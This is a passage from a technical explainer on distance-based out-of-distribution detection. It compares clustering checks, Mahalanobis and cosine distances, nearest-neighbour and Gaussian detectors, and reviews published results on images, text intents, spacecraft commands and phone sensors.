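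Source code poses a similar problem, because two functions can differ only in the few statements that create a security flaw. *Deep Learning-Based Out-of-distribution Source Code Data Identification* (Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to select those statements before it computes the embedding. The training requires examples that people have labelled as vulnerable or safe.

A simpler option is to split a text into sentences, check each one, and flag the text if any sentence is too far from the clusters. The developers then need to calibrate the threshold on the highest sentence score in each normal text, just as they would use the highest score from a robot's whole attempt at a task.

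### Three ways to measure distance

The three most common distances between an input x and a centroid c are:

- Euclidean: ‖x − c‖
- Cosine: 1 − (x·c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖)
- Mahalanobis: √((x − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − c))

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. A difference adds more to the distance in directions where the data vary less. If the features are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing the difference in each feature by that feature's standard deviation. Some papers do this even when the features are correlated, and call it the standardised Euclidean distance.

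The choice can reverse the check's decisions. Suppose a pump's normal readings average 60 degrees and 4 millimetres per second, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The two usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. If these readings follow a Gaussian distribution, each limit in the table accepts 95% of them.

| Temperature, vibration | Euclidean (limit 19.7) | Standardised (limit 2.72) | Mahalanobis (limit 2.45) |
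|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 6) | 20.1, flag | 2.83, flag | 2.05, accept |
| (75, 2.5) | 15.1, accept | 2.12, accept | 6.71, flag |
| (60, 9) | 5.0, accept | 5.00, flag | 11.47, flag |

With plain Euclidean distance, the detector accepts (60, 9) even though the vibration is five standard deviations too high, because a difference of 5 is small compared with the usual variation in temperature. Scaling the features fixes this.

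However, scaling doesn't account for the correlation. At (80, 6), the pump is hot and vibrating strongly, as it would be under a heavy load. At (75, 2.5), it is hot but vibrating less than usual, which breaks the normal pattern. Only the Mahalanobis distance accepts the first reading and flags the second.

The right decisions depend on which faults occur. For example, if the only danger is overheating, the detector should flag (80, 6). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the general point that the best distance depends on the OOD data, which developers usually don't have when they build a detector.

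### Fitting the distance to k-means

K-means uses Euclidean distance to form clusters, so Euclidean distance is a natural choice for checking inputs too. It also gives each cluster a round edge that a single radius can describe. If developers cluster with one distance and check inputs with another, the centroids and radii may fit the data poorly.

Ordinary k-means can be given the benefits of Mahalanobis distance by whitening the data first, which removes correlations and gives every direction a variance of 1. *ReMaD* (2026) explains that Euclidean distance between whitened points is the same as Mahalanobis distance between the original points. The spheres that k-means finds in the whitened data therefore correspond to ellipsoids in the original space.

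The covariance matrix used for whitening should describe the variation within clusters. A matrix computed from the whole dataset also includes the variation between clusters, so whitening with it would shrink the gaps between them. Developers can run k-means once, subtract each point's cluster centroid from it, and calculate a shared covariance matrix from the differences. They can then whiten the data with that matrix and cluster again.

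Cosine distance also has a Euclidean equivalent. If developers divide each embedding by its length, all the points lie on a sphere of radius 1, and for any two of them

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. Vectors at 60 degrees are 1 apart, and vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart. Ranking points by Euclidean distance then gives the same order as ranking them by cosine distance.

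Scaling the embeddings to unit length doesn't give their centroids unit length. For example, the mean of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 and lies inside the unit sphere. The average squared distance of a cluster's members from their centroid is 1 − ‖c‖², so a longer centroid means a tighter cluster. Developers can therefore use the centroids unscaled with the usual radii, but they need to rescale them to unit length if they want pure cosine distance.

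Dividing a vector by its length discards information. Pump readings of (30, 2) and (90, 6) point in the same direction, so they would become identical, even if one is normal and the other dangerous. The length of an embedding is often less relevant, but only a test can show whether it is safe to ignore. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that whether cosine or Mahalanobis distance did better depended on how the network was trained.

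### Distances in high dimensions

In an embedding with hundreds of coordinates, nearly all the points in a cluster can be at about the same distance from its centre. Suppose a cluster follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 384 independent directions. A point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 384 squared deviations that average 1 each, so a typical distance is √384 ≈ 19.6. Squared deviations above and below 1 largely cancel out in the sum, so the distances have a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

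Now suppose an OOD input differs from the normal ones by 3 standard deviations in one direction. Its typical distance is

√(384 + 3²) ≈ 19.82

which is only 0.23 more than normal. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the check would catch about 10% of such inputs. A test of that one direction alone would catch 85% of them.

The shift has to be about 7 standard deviations in a single direction, or 0.35 standard deviations in each of the 384 directions, for the check to catch half of the inputs. The check is therefore better suited to inputs that differ slightly in many ways than to inputs that differ moderately in one.

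The centroid is also very atypical of its cluster. Almost none of the cluster's points are within 17 units of it, yet an input exactly at the centroid gets a perfect score because its distance is zero. An input could get a near-perfect score if it contains so little information that its embedding is close to the average.

OOD inputs can score as more normal than normal ones. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) filtered the slow waves out of brain recordings and measured the Mahalanobis distance of their embeddings. The AUROC was as low as 25%, so the filtered recordings usually scored as closer to the known classes than unaltered recordings did. A lower limit on distance, also set with held-out data, could catch some inputs of this kind.

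Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so their distances are less concentrated. Write λ₁ to λ_d for the variances along the main directions of the data. The participation ratio measures how many directions matter:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

For normally distributed data, the standard deviation of the squared distance is √(2/PR) times its average. The standard deviation is therefore 7% of the average if all 384 directions vary equally, but 32% if PR is 20.

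### Reducing the number of dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training data vary most and discards the rest. This can help a great deal if the discarded directions contain only noise. Suppose 20 directions remain, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the OOD inputs are shifted by 3 along one of them. The shift raises the typical distance from 4.47 to 5.39, and the check catches more than a third of these inputs instead of a tenth.

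PCA can also discard the information that would reveal a problem. If a pump's pressure never changed in the training data, PCA will drop pressure, even though a burst pipe would change it immediately. *Beyond the Class Subspace* found a similar effect in image networks. In 38 of 40 experiments with ordinary training, OOD images had more of their embedding outside the main directions of the training data than normal images did.

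Developers can keep some of this information by measuring the length of the part of x that PCA discards, ‖x − p(x)‖, where p(x) is the point rebuilt from the remaining directions. An unusually large length is a reason to flag an input, even if the input is close to a centroid in the reduced space.

Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions in which the training data vary least. This helps if OOD inputs differ from the training data in those directions, but otherwise it magnifies noise. *ReMaD* therefore removes some of the low-variance directions before calculating the distance. Whether those directions contain noise or useful evidence depends on the data, so developers should compare the options on withheld groups.

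### Estimating covariance from too few examples

Mahalanobis distance also needs a lot of data. A covariance matrix for 384 features has 73,920 different numbers to estimate, and one for 2,000 features has about two million. Unless there are more training points than features, the estimated matrix has zero variance in at least one direction, so it has no inverse and the distance can't be computed. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports poor detection of unfamiliar user requests with a matrix estimated from 60 examples.

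Even a few thousand examples may not be enough. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, drew 5,000 training points from a normal distribution in 2,000 dimensions and estimated its covariance. New points from the same distribution were much further from the fitted centre than the training points. For n training points in d dimensions, the average squared distance is d for training points but about

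d × n / (n − d)

for new points. That gives typical distances of 44.7 and 57.7. They concluded that OOD inputs had to be more than 62 units away to stand out from new normal ones. With 20,000 training points, this fell to 50.

Held-out data can correct the false-alarm rate but can't restore the lost ability to detect small shifts. Maciejewski and colleagues shifted a group of OOD points by 8 units and found that their distances were almost the same as those of normal points. Using 50,000 training points instead of 5,000 separated them better. But even a perfect covariance matrix would give an AUROC of only about 76% for this shift, so some of the difficulty comes from the concentration of distances. With a shift of 32 units, errors in the estimated matrix no longer mattered.

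One remedy is to estimate a single covariance matrix for all the clusters. Another is to keep only the variance of each feature and ignore correlations, which needs just d numbers. Maciejewski and colleagues found in tests on image networks that neither remedy was best in every test, and that plain Euclidean distance sometimes beat the Mahalanobis versions.

Shrinkage is a compromise that mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one:

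Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ_estimated + α v I

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the result is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and with α = 1 it is a rescaled Euclidean distance. In the scaled pump example, the variances along the two main directions are 1.9 and 0.1. With α = 0.2 they become 1.72 and 0.28, so the distance of (75, 2.5) falls from 6.7 to 4.0. The direction with the least variance still counts the most, but an error in its estimated variance changes the distance less. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix.

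Takubo, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous*, used this method to check commands to a spacecraft. Their system turns written instructions into flight paths for six kinds of manoeuvre. The monitor averages a command's token embeddings and measures the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the centroid of each manoeuvre's training commands. Each manoeuvre has its own covariance matrix, estimated with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The shrinkage matters because each manoeuvre had only 100 command templates for training, although the system filled them with different numbers.

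They tested the monitor with 200 command templates for two unsupported manoeuvres, colliding with another spacecraft and grasping one to stop it tumbling. The monitor rejected all 200 and classified nearly all of 2,000 valid commands correctly. This shows that averaged embeddings and a simple distance can be enough when the permitted commands form a few tight groups. The test was fairly easy, however, because a language model wrote all the commands from similar prompts and the unsupported ones covered only two manoeuvres. Human operators may phrase valid commands less predictably.

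### Correcting for the length of embeddings

Large training sets don't solve every problem with Mahalanobis distance. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied networks trained on ImageNet's more than one million images and found that detection varied widely between networks that were equally good at classification.

They traced much of this to the lengths of the embeddings. If each class followed a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix, its embeddings would have similar lengths, for the same reason that distances concentrate in high dimensions. In several networks, the lengths varied widely both within and between classes. Longer embeddings tended to get larger distances, whether or not the image was OOD. Black or other single-colour images often have short embeddings, so the detector could accept them.

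Mahalanobis++ divides every embedding by its length before estimating the class means and the covariance matrix, and does the same with each new input. Across 44 networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, this reduced the average share of OOD images accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%. For one network, SwinV2-B, the share fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. That network had also accepted at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial images, but did so in none of them after normalisation.

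Normalisation made detection worse for three of the 44 networks. In two of them, the embeddings already had consistent lengths, so normalisation had little to correct. For one of these, the share of OOD images accepted rose from 21.0% to 23.9%. The experiments used the means of labelled classes and a shared covariance matrix, so the gain from normalisation may differ for k-means clusters with Euclidean radii.

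## How does it compare with nearest neighbours and Gaussian models?

The clustering check summarises the training data with a limited number of centroids. Other distance-based detectors keep more detail or less, which affects what they can detect, how much memory they need and how fast they run.

### From one summary to every training point

A Gaussian model fits a normal distribution to the embeddings, using their mean and covariance matrix, and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean. The coarsest detector fits one Gaussian to all the training data, and a finer one fits a Gaussian to each class. The clustering check can be finer still, because it can split a class into several clusters. A nearest-neighbour detector keeps every training point and measures the input's distance to the closest ones.

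The table shows how much each detector stores for a million embeddings of 384 numbers in 1,000 classes, at four bytes per number.

| Detector | What it stores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 1 mean, 1 covariance matrix | 0.3 MB |
| One Gaussian per class, shared matrix | 1,000 means, 1 matrix | 1.8 MB |
| One Gaussian per class, separate matrices | 1,000 means, 1,000 matrices | 297 MB |
| 100 clusters | 100 centroids and radii | 0.15 MB |
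| Nearest neighbours | 1,000,000 embeddings | 1.5 GB |

A hundred centroids take even less space than a single Gaussian. With 384 features, the Gaussian's covariance matrix has 384 × 384 entries, compared with 100 × 384 for the centroids. The centroids describe where the data lie rather than their overall shape, which the matrix describes.

How much detail a detector needs depends on how close OOD inputs come to the training data. Suppose 1,000 training points are evenly spaced around a ring of radius 10. A single Gaussian has its mean in the empty middle, so it rates an input there as perfectly typical. Twelve clusters, each with a radius of about 2.5, exclude the middle but can let through an input one unit outside the ring. A nearest-neighbour detector can flag that input, since the training points are only 0.06 apart. But 60 clusters would flag it too, because their radii are about 0.5.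 Keeping all 1,000 points helps only if OOD inputs come even closer to the ring.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

Chemists were already using average distances to the nearest training compounds when Stanforth wrote his thesis in 2008. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a similar rule to the embeddings of image classifiers:

1. Divide every training embedding by its length and store the result.
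2. Do the same with the new input's embedding, to get z.
3. Calculate the distance from z to every stored embedding, and take the k-th smallest, r_k(z).
4. Flag the input if r_k(z) is above a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

Here k is the number of neighbours, not clusters. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to stray training points, because a single stray point near the input can't make the input's k-th nearest neighbour close.

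Dividing embeddings by their length was essential, and reduced the share of accepted OOD images by 61 percentage points. Without this step, distances between in-distribution images were large because their embeddings tended to be longer.

Sun and colleagues got their main result with a network trained on ImageNet using supervised contrastive training. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the nearest-neighbour rule accepted 38.5% of OOD images, compared with 63.2% for a Gaussian per class. They attribute the difference to the Gaussian assumption, and a statistical test confirmed that the embeddings of each class weren't normally distributed. Having too little data per class may also have contributed, because ImageNet has only about 1,000 images per class and the embeddings had 2,048 coordinates.

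The rule did almost as well with a random 1% of the training images, or about ten per class, accepting 39.2% of OOD images. The best k fell from 1,000 to 10. In both cases, k was about the number of stored images per class, so the rule measured the distance from an input within which there were about as many stored images as one class has. It evidently didn't need most of the detail in the full training set, which is encouraging for using clusters, although Sun and colleagues didn't test k-means.

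Processing an image took 10.5 milliseconds with an exact nearest-neighbour search of the full training set, compared with 7.0 for softmax confidence and 28.3 for the Gaussian models. Approximate search, which examines only the most promising part of the stored data, can take milliseconds even with billions of images. This narrows the gap in speed between nearest neighbours and clusters, but the system still has to store the embeddings or compressed versions of them.

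Keeping every training point doesn't solve the problem of uneven density. In the ten-point example, the nearest neighbour is 1.41 away for each point in group A and 4.24 away for each point in group B. A single threshold that suits group B must therefore be about 4.24. With that threshold, the nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1 accepts (6, 6), which lies in the gap between the groups, because it is only 2.83 from (8, 8). The clustering check with separate radii flags (6, 6) as out-of-distribution.

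A method called the local outlier factor addresses this by comparing the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. But this doesn't always improve detection. In Sun and colleagues' test with CIFAR-10, the local outlier factor accepted 40.1% of OOD images, while the plain neighbour rule accepted 11.1%.

### The ranking changes with the network

Later tests don't support a general preference for nearest neighbours over Gaussian models. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on OpenOOD, a benchmark that gives every detector the same trained networks and test images. It also tested its own method, which fits a box to each cluster.

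The table shows AUROCs for networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers. "Near" OOD images resemble the training classes more than "far" ones do. Relative Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the nearest class minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the data.

| Network and OOD images | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Boxes |
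|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, far | 74.3% | 86.4% | 90.2% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-50, near | 55.4% | 77.0% | 71.1% | 78.6% |
| ViT-B/16, far | 92.6% | 92.6% | 90.8% | 92.0% |
| ViT-B/16, near | 79.0% | 80.1% | 74.1% | 82.3% |
| Swin-T, far | 91.5% | 92.3% | 89.4% | 93.0% |
| Swin-T, near | 75.2% | 78.3% | 71.6% | 83.0% |

Nearest neighbours did much better than plain Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50 but worse on both transformers. However, Sun and colleagues had found that nearest neighbours did better on a ViT-B/16 for all four of their OOD datasets. The two studies used different test images and may have used differently trained copies of the network. Developers therefore can't rely on a published ranking, even one for the same architecture.

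Methods that don't use distance can also do better than either. On ResNet-50, SCALE, which rescales a network's internal activations before calculating its score, had AUROCs of 96.5% for far-OOD images and 81.4% for near-OOD images.

### Putting boxes around the clusters

Yahiaoui and colleagues use boxes as another way to give clusters a boundary. For each cluster, their detector records the smallest and largest value of every feature among the cluster's training examples. It scores an input against each cluster by how many of the input's features fall outside these ranges, or by how far outside they fall in total, and keeps the lowest score.

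In the ten-point example, group B's box runs from 8 to 14 in both features. The input (14.5, 11) is inside group B's circle but outside its box, by 0.5 in one feature. The input (6, 6) is outside the box by 2 in each feature, a total of 4. A box requires two numbers per feature, compared with one for a centroid.

The method divides each class into about √n clusters, where n is the number of training images in the class. For CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class, that makes about 70 clusters per class and 700 in total. The detector compares an input with the clusters of the network's predicted class. The version in the table instead compares it with the clusters of every class and averages the scores, weighted by the network's softmax probabilities.

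Much of the boxes' advantage comes from including features from earlier layers, while the usual nearest-neighbour detector uses only the layer before the final one. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, boxes using only that layer had an AUROC of 92.5% for far OOD images and 90.0% for near ones, compared with 93.0% and 90.6% for nearest neighbours. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 83.5% and 79.6% for boxes, and 82.4% and 80.2% for nearest neighbours. So replacing the individual training points with clusters made little difference to detection. Adding features from earlier layers raised the boxes' AUROC for far OOD images to 94.5% with CIFAR-10 and 88.0% with CIFAR-100.

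On ImageNet, the averaging over classes also mattered. It raised the AUROC for far OOD images on ResNet-50 from 91.8% to 95.1%.

K-means did worse in this method than complete-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest distance between their furthest members. Complete linkage suits boxes because it avoids grouping distant points, and a single distant point can stretch a box a long way. K-means limits the average squared distance, which better suits spheres with a percentile radius, so this result doesn't show that complete linkage would improve the ordinary clustering check.

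### Replacing the neighbour search

The most direct comparison of k-means with nearest neighbours is on text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to classify newsgroup posts, bank customers' questions, requests to a virtual assistant or news articles. They usually held back some classes as OOD texts.

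They also tested their own soft-clustering method, NNK-Means, which rebuilds each input from a mixture of several nearby centres with non-negative weights and uses the reconstruction error as the score. For example, if two centres are at (4, 0) and (0, 4), an input at (2, 2) is 2.83 from both, but an equal mixture of the two reproduces it exactly. This helps if the training data run continuously from one centre to the other, but if there is a real gap between them, the method can miss out-of-distribution inputs that fall in it.

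The table gives AUROCs for six of the tests, with approximate numbers of training texts.

| Training data | Training texts | K-means centroids | Nearest neighbour | K-means | NNK-Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, half the classes | 7,500 | 500 | 81.4% | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups, three-quarters | 11,300 | 500 | 82.3% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Banking77, three-quarters | 6,800 | 1,000 | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.6% |
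| CLINC150 | 15,000 | 2,000 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| AG News, half | 56,400 | 4,000 | 83.8% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| AG News, three-quarters | 84,600 | 500 | 93.1% | 93.5% | 93.2% |

K-means matched the nearest-neighbour rule with far fewer stored points. In the last row, 500 centroids replaced about 84,600 texts without any loss. It was also faster, taking 0.9 seconds to score the AG News test set, compared with 18.5 seconds for nearest neighbours and 1.4 for NNK-Means. (In the other two Banking77 tests, k-means had almost as many centroids as there were training texts, so its near-identical results mean little.)

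The comparison slightly favours clustering because Gulati and colleagues chose the number of clusters using validation data that included OOD texts, but always used k = 1 for the nearest-neighbour rule. Developers without OOD examples might choose a worse number of clusters.

Soft clustering made little difference in these tests, even though it used at least as many centres as k-means. It helped more with embeddings from a model that hadn't been trained on the task. With those embeddings and a quarter of the newsgroups as training data, soft clustering had an AUROC of 75.5%, compared with 71.8% for nearest neighbours and 70.4% for k-means.

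Some of the remaining mistakes were unrelated to how much detail the detector kept. One OOD text came from a medical newsgroup but advertised second-hand amplifier boards, so it resembled the for-sale posts in the training data. A nearest-neighbour search would probably also find close matches for it.

Clusters can replace neighbours in methods that don't measure distance to a centroid. Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (2018) finds an input's nearest neighbours at several layers of a network and checks whether they mostly belong to the same class at every layer. Disagreement between layers suggests that the input is OOD. Lehmann and Ebner (2022), in *Calculating the Credibility of Test Samples at Inference*, replace each of these searches with k-means. They reduce each layer's activations to two dimensions, cluster them and store the mix of classes in each cluster. If the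 input's clusters at the different layers have no class in common, the input gets a credibility of zero. Otherwise, its credibility depends on how common the shared classes are in those clusters.

This cut the time to process the test images from 304 to 24 seconds for a network trained on handwritten digits, and from 681 to 143 seconds for one trained on CIFAR-10. For the CIFAR-10 network, the cluster method gave normal images an average credibility of 0.75 and images of house numbers 0.45. The neighbour method gave them 0.53 and 0.22, so the gap between the averages was about the same. But averages don't show how much the scores overlap, so it isn't clear how many OOD images either method would catch at a given false-alarm rate. Lehmann and Ebner's cluster method also needs a distance limit if inputs may be far from all the clusters, because without one such an input can still inherit the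 classes of its nearest cluster.

### Stanforth's chemical tests

Stanforth compared his smoothed cluster measure with nearest neighbours and with leverage, a form of Mahalanobis distance from a single centre. One test, with 13,066 compounds and 17 clusters, checked how stable each measure was under retraining. The deviation at the boundary was 0.0245 for the cluster measure, 0.0287 for leverage and 0.0369 for nearest neighbours.

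The instability of nearest neighbours fits his argument that keeping every point preserves noise. But stability alone doesn't make a good detector, since a check that accepted every input would be perfectly stable.

He also tested whether a chemical model's predictions were more accurate for compounds inside the domain. The prediction error was 1.733 model standard deviations for all 50 compounds. For compounds inside the domain, it was 1.657 using the cluster measure and 1.667 using nearest neighbours. Only four compounds lay outside the domain, so one or two unusual ones could account for the improvement. The result reached 91% significance, below the customary 95%. This is weak evidence that the cluster measure identifies less reliable predictions, and the difference between clusters and neighbours is too small to show which is better.

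### Adding a wider view

A detector can also combine nearby detail with a broad summary. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, add a nearest-neighbour score to a Gaussian one:

score = −√n · log r + log p

Here r is the distance to the input's neighbours, n is the number of features, and p is the input's density under the Gaussian. A low score suggests an OOD input. The neighbour part uses the second-to-last layer, while the Gaussian part uses the smallest and largest values entering each activation layer.

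With CIFAR-10 as the training data, this raised the AUROC of nearest neighbours from 93.0% to 94.6% for far OOD images and from 90.6% to 91.1% for near ones. With CIFAR-100, it rose from 82.4% to 85.9% for far images but fell from 80.2% to 78.8% for near ones. On ImageNet, the gains were less than one percentage point. In a test on 500 scanned documents, the number of mistakes fell from 79 to 39.

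Adding the Gaussian part helps when it detects something that the neighbours miss, but can otherwise hurt. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the Gaussian part alone had an AUROC of 98.8% on house numbers, and adding it raised the neighbours' AUROC from 84.2% to 97.7%. On handwritten digits, its AUROC was only 60.4%, and adding it lowered the neighbours' AUROC from 82.4% to 77.7%. As with the boxes, some of the gain probably comes from using more layers. Rajasekaran and colleagues' method also saves no space, because it still stores the neighbours.

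A cheaper source of extra information is the distance to the other centroids. Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *NCDD*, use this to find signs of disease in images of the digestive tract, with a network trained only on healthy landmarks. Training a classifier tends to push its classes apart, so a normal image should be close to one class centroid and far from the rest. An image of an unfamiliar condition is more likely to end up somewhere between them. In its basic form, their score is

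NCDD = (sum of distances to all other centroids) − (distance to the nearest centroid)

and low scores are suspicious. Suppose three centroids are each 10 units apart. An input one unit from its own centroid and about 10 from the others scores 19. An input exactly in the middle is 5.8 from all three, so it scores only 5.8.

On one dataset, the distance to the nearest of three class centroids accepted 33.5% of OOD images at the usual 95% threshold. Including the other centroids reduced this to 32.4%, and weighting the two parts by the size of the embedding reduced it to 30.9%. Nearest neighbours, which searches the training set, accepted 36.0%, so even the distance to the nearest centroid alone did slightly better. By AUROC, however, nearest neighbours did slightly better than the full NCDD score, with 86.6% against 85.7%.

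The basic score has a serious weakness as a coverage check, because it can rise as an input moves away from all the training data. An input about 100 units from each of the three centroids scores about 100, so it seems far more normal than the input that scored 19. Developers who use this score should therefore keep an upper limit on the distance to the nearest centroid. Pokhrel and colleagues' score also relies on the centroids representing separate classes. If k-means divides one continuous group into several clusters, many normal inputs will lie between two centroids.

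### When clusters are detailed enough

Clusters describe the training data in enough detail if OOD inputs usually lie outside the clusters' spheres. This is most likely when the training data form compact groups and the OOD inputs are about a different subject, as in many of the text tests. Clusters are most useful on devices with little memory, or when the training set is too large or too sensitive to ship with the model.

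Clusters describe the training data coarsely, so they are worse at detecting OOD inputs that fall into holes or gaps smaller than a cluster, or just to the side of a thin, curved band of training data. Using more clusters can help, as it did for the ring, until each cluster has too few training points to set a reliable radius.

Before deployment, when memory matters less, developers can measure how much detection accuracy they lose by storing clusters instead of every training point. They can build a nearest-neighbour detector from the full training set and compare it with the cluster detector on withheld groups, at the same false-alarm rate. If the nearest-neighbour detector catches 86% of the withheld inputs and the cluster detector catches 84%, the clusters are probably good enough. If the cluster detector catches only 60%, it is worth trying more clusters or storing a random sample of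 the training points. A sample of 10,000 embeddings with 384 numbers each takes only 15 MB. If both detectors do badly, the embedding is more likely to be the problem than the clustering, and storing more points is unlikely to help.

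## How well has it worked on sensors, text, robots and agents?

In applied systems, distance checks have performed anywhere from near-perfectly to no better than guessing. Some systems use k-means with many centroids, while others use a single centroid or compare each input with individual training examples. Much of the difference in results also comes from the choice of OOD inputs and score.

### Recognising activities from phone sensors

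Balditsyn and colleagues tested the plain version of the check, with k-means centroids and one global threshold, in a system that recognises phone users' activities. They trained an autoencoder to fill in motion signals that were mostly hidden, then ran k-means on its codes. The check worked best with more clusters than there were combinations of activity and body position. Mahalanobis and cosine distance did not do significantly better than Euclidean distance.

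The training recordings came from RealWorld, a dataset with 125 hours of movement by 15 people doing eight activities. The researchers withheld all recordings of running and all recordings of one person, and used a fifth of the rest for validation. They tested the system on the running, on the withheld person, and on HHAR, a separate dataset with different devices and sensor positions and some different activities.

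The distance check was compared with two other measures. Reconstruction loss measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds a signal. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier 100 times with random parts switched off and measures how much its predictions vary. A "cascade" flags an input if any of the three methods does. Each method's threshold was the 99th percentile of its scores on the validation data.

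Their score is the share of predictions that get the right flag:

score = (correct predictions with a green flag + wrong predictions with a red flag) / all predictions

| Test data | Distance check | Reconstruction loss | Monte Carlo dropout | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New activity | 70.19% | 77.00% | 20.92% | 78.52% |
| New person | 72.99% | 71.18% | 73.87% | 71.39% |
| New dataset | 70.29% | 54.73% | 39.92% | 80.25% |
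| Validation | 80.25% | 79.64% | 80.57% | 78.66% |

This score penalises a check for flagging an unfamiliar input that the classifier happens to get right. For example, the classifier may still recognise that someone is walking when they carry their phone in an unusual way. A coverage check should flag that input, but doing so lowers its score.

The result for the new activity, running, is hard to interpret because the paper's table and text conflict. The classifier has no label for running, so all its predictions there are wrong, and the score is the share of inputs flagged. According to the table, the distance check caught 70% of the running. But according to the text, the check "fails entirely" on a new activity because activities overlap in the autoencoder's codes. That explanation is odd, because the researchers chose running for its clear separation from the other activities. The cascade's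 score doesn't resolve the conflict, because it is only 1.5 points above that of reconstruction loss alone, which would happen if the distance check flagged mostly the same inputs or if it flagged hardly any.

The validation scores are also inconsistent with the rest of the paper. Each method should flag about 1% of the validation inputs, and the paper reports that the classifier is more than 95% accurate on them. At most 5% of predictions would then be wrong with a green flag, and at most 1% would be correct with a red flag, so the score should be at least 94%. A score of 80% with 1% flagged requires an accuracy of 79% to 81%.

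For the new person, all the methods scored between 71% and 74%. The comparison doesn't include a check that never flags anything, which would score the same as the classifier's accuracy, so it isn't clear that the flags helped. The best evidence for the distance check is the new dataset, where it beat both other methods and the cascade did even better. But a check could also score well there by flagging nearly everything, if the classifier was usually wrong. Separate flag rates for correct and wrong predictions would show whether this happened.

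The distance check took 2.8 seconds for 10,000 samples, compared with 226 seconds for reconstruction loss and 380 for dropout. The cascade runs reconstruction loss first and stops as soon as one check flags the input. Since one flag is enough, the order doesn't affect the decision, and running the distance check first would save time on every input it flags.

### Turning away requests that a system can't handle

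Text assistants often sort requests into a fixed list of "intents", such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection...*, put a clustering check in front of such a classifier. It works as follows:

1. A small sentence encoder with 22 million parameters turns each training request into 384 numbers, which the system scales to unit length.
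2. K-means finds two centroids for each intent.
3. Each cluster gets a radius equal to the mean distance of its members plus λ standard deviations. The distance is the standardised Euclidean one, with each cluster's own standard deviations.
4. The system rejects a new request if its normalised distance to every centroid exceeds 1. Otherwise, small language models choose the intent.

The researchers treated a quarter, half or three-quarters of the intents in each dataset as known, and the rest as out of scope. The datasets contain questions for a virtual assistant (CLINC150), programming questions (StackOverflow) and bank customers' questions (Banking77). The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many of a category's inputs the system finds with how often it is right when it assigns an input to that category. "Best other" is the highest score among seven earlier methods.

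| Dataset | Known intents | Out-of-scope F1 | Best other | Known-intent F1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 25% | 95.0% | 93.6% | 71.8% | 79.6% |
| CLINC150 | 50% | 92.0% | 90.1% | 80.0% | 85.6% |
| CLINC150 | 75% | 87.1% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 89.0% |
| StackOverflow | 25% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 73.6% | 80.9% |
| StackOverflow | 50% | 89.7% | 88.9% | 75.5% | 86.7% |
| StackOverflow | 75% | 75.6% | 74.6% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
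| Banking77 | 25% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 75.8% | 73.1% |
| Banking77 | 50% | 88.2% | 79.9% | 74.9% | 82.5% |
| Banking77 | 75% | 86.5% | 69.4% | 70.3% | 86.4% |

The system was the best at detecting out-of-scope requests in all nine tests, by a wide margin on Banking77 and by one or two points on the other datasets. But it handled known intents worse than the best earlier method in eight of the nine tests.

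Xu and colleagues attribute the system's errors to the language models that choose the intent, and the results support this when most intents are known. If a quarter of the CLINC150 test requests are out of scope, an F1 of 87.1% means the check misclassifies at most about 7% of all requests as in or out of scope. The complete system gets 20% wrong, so most of its mistakes happen after the check.

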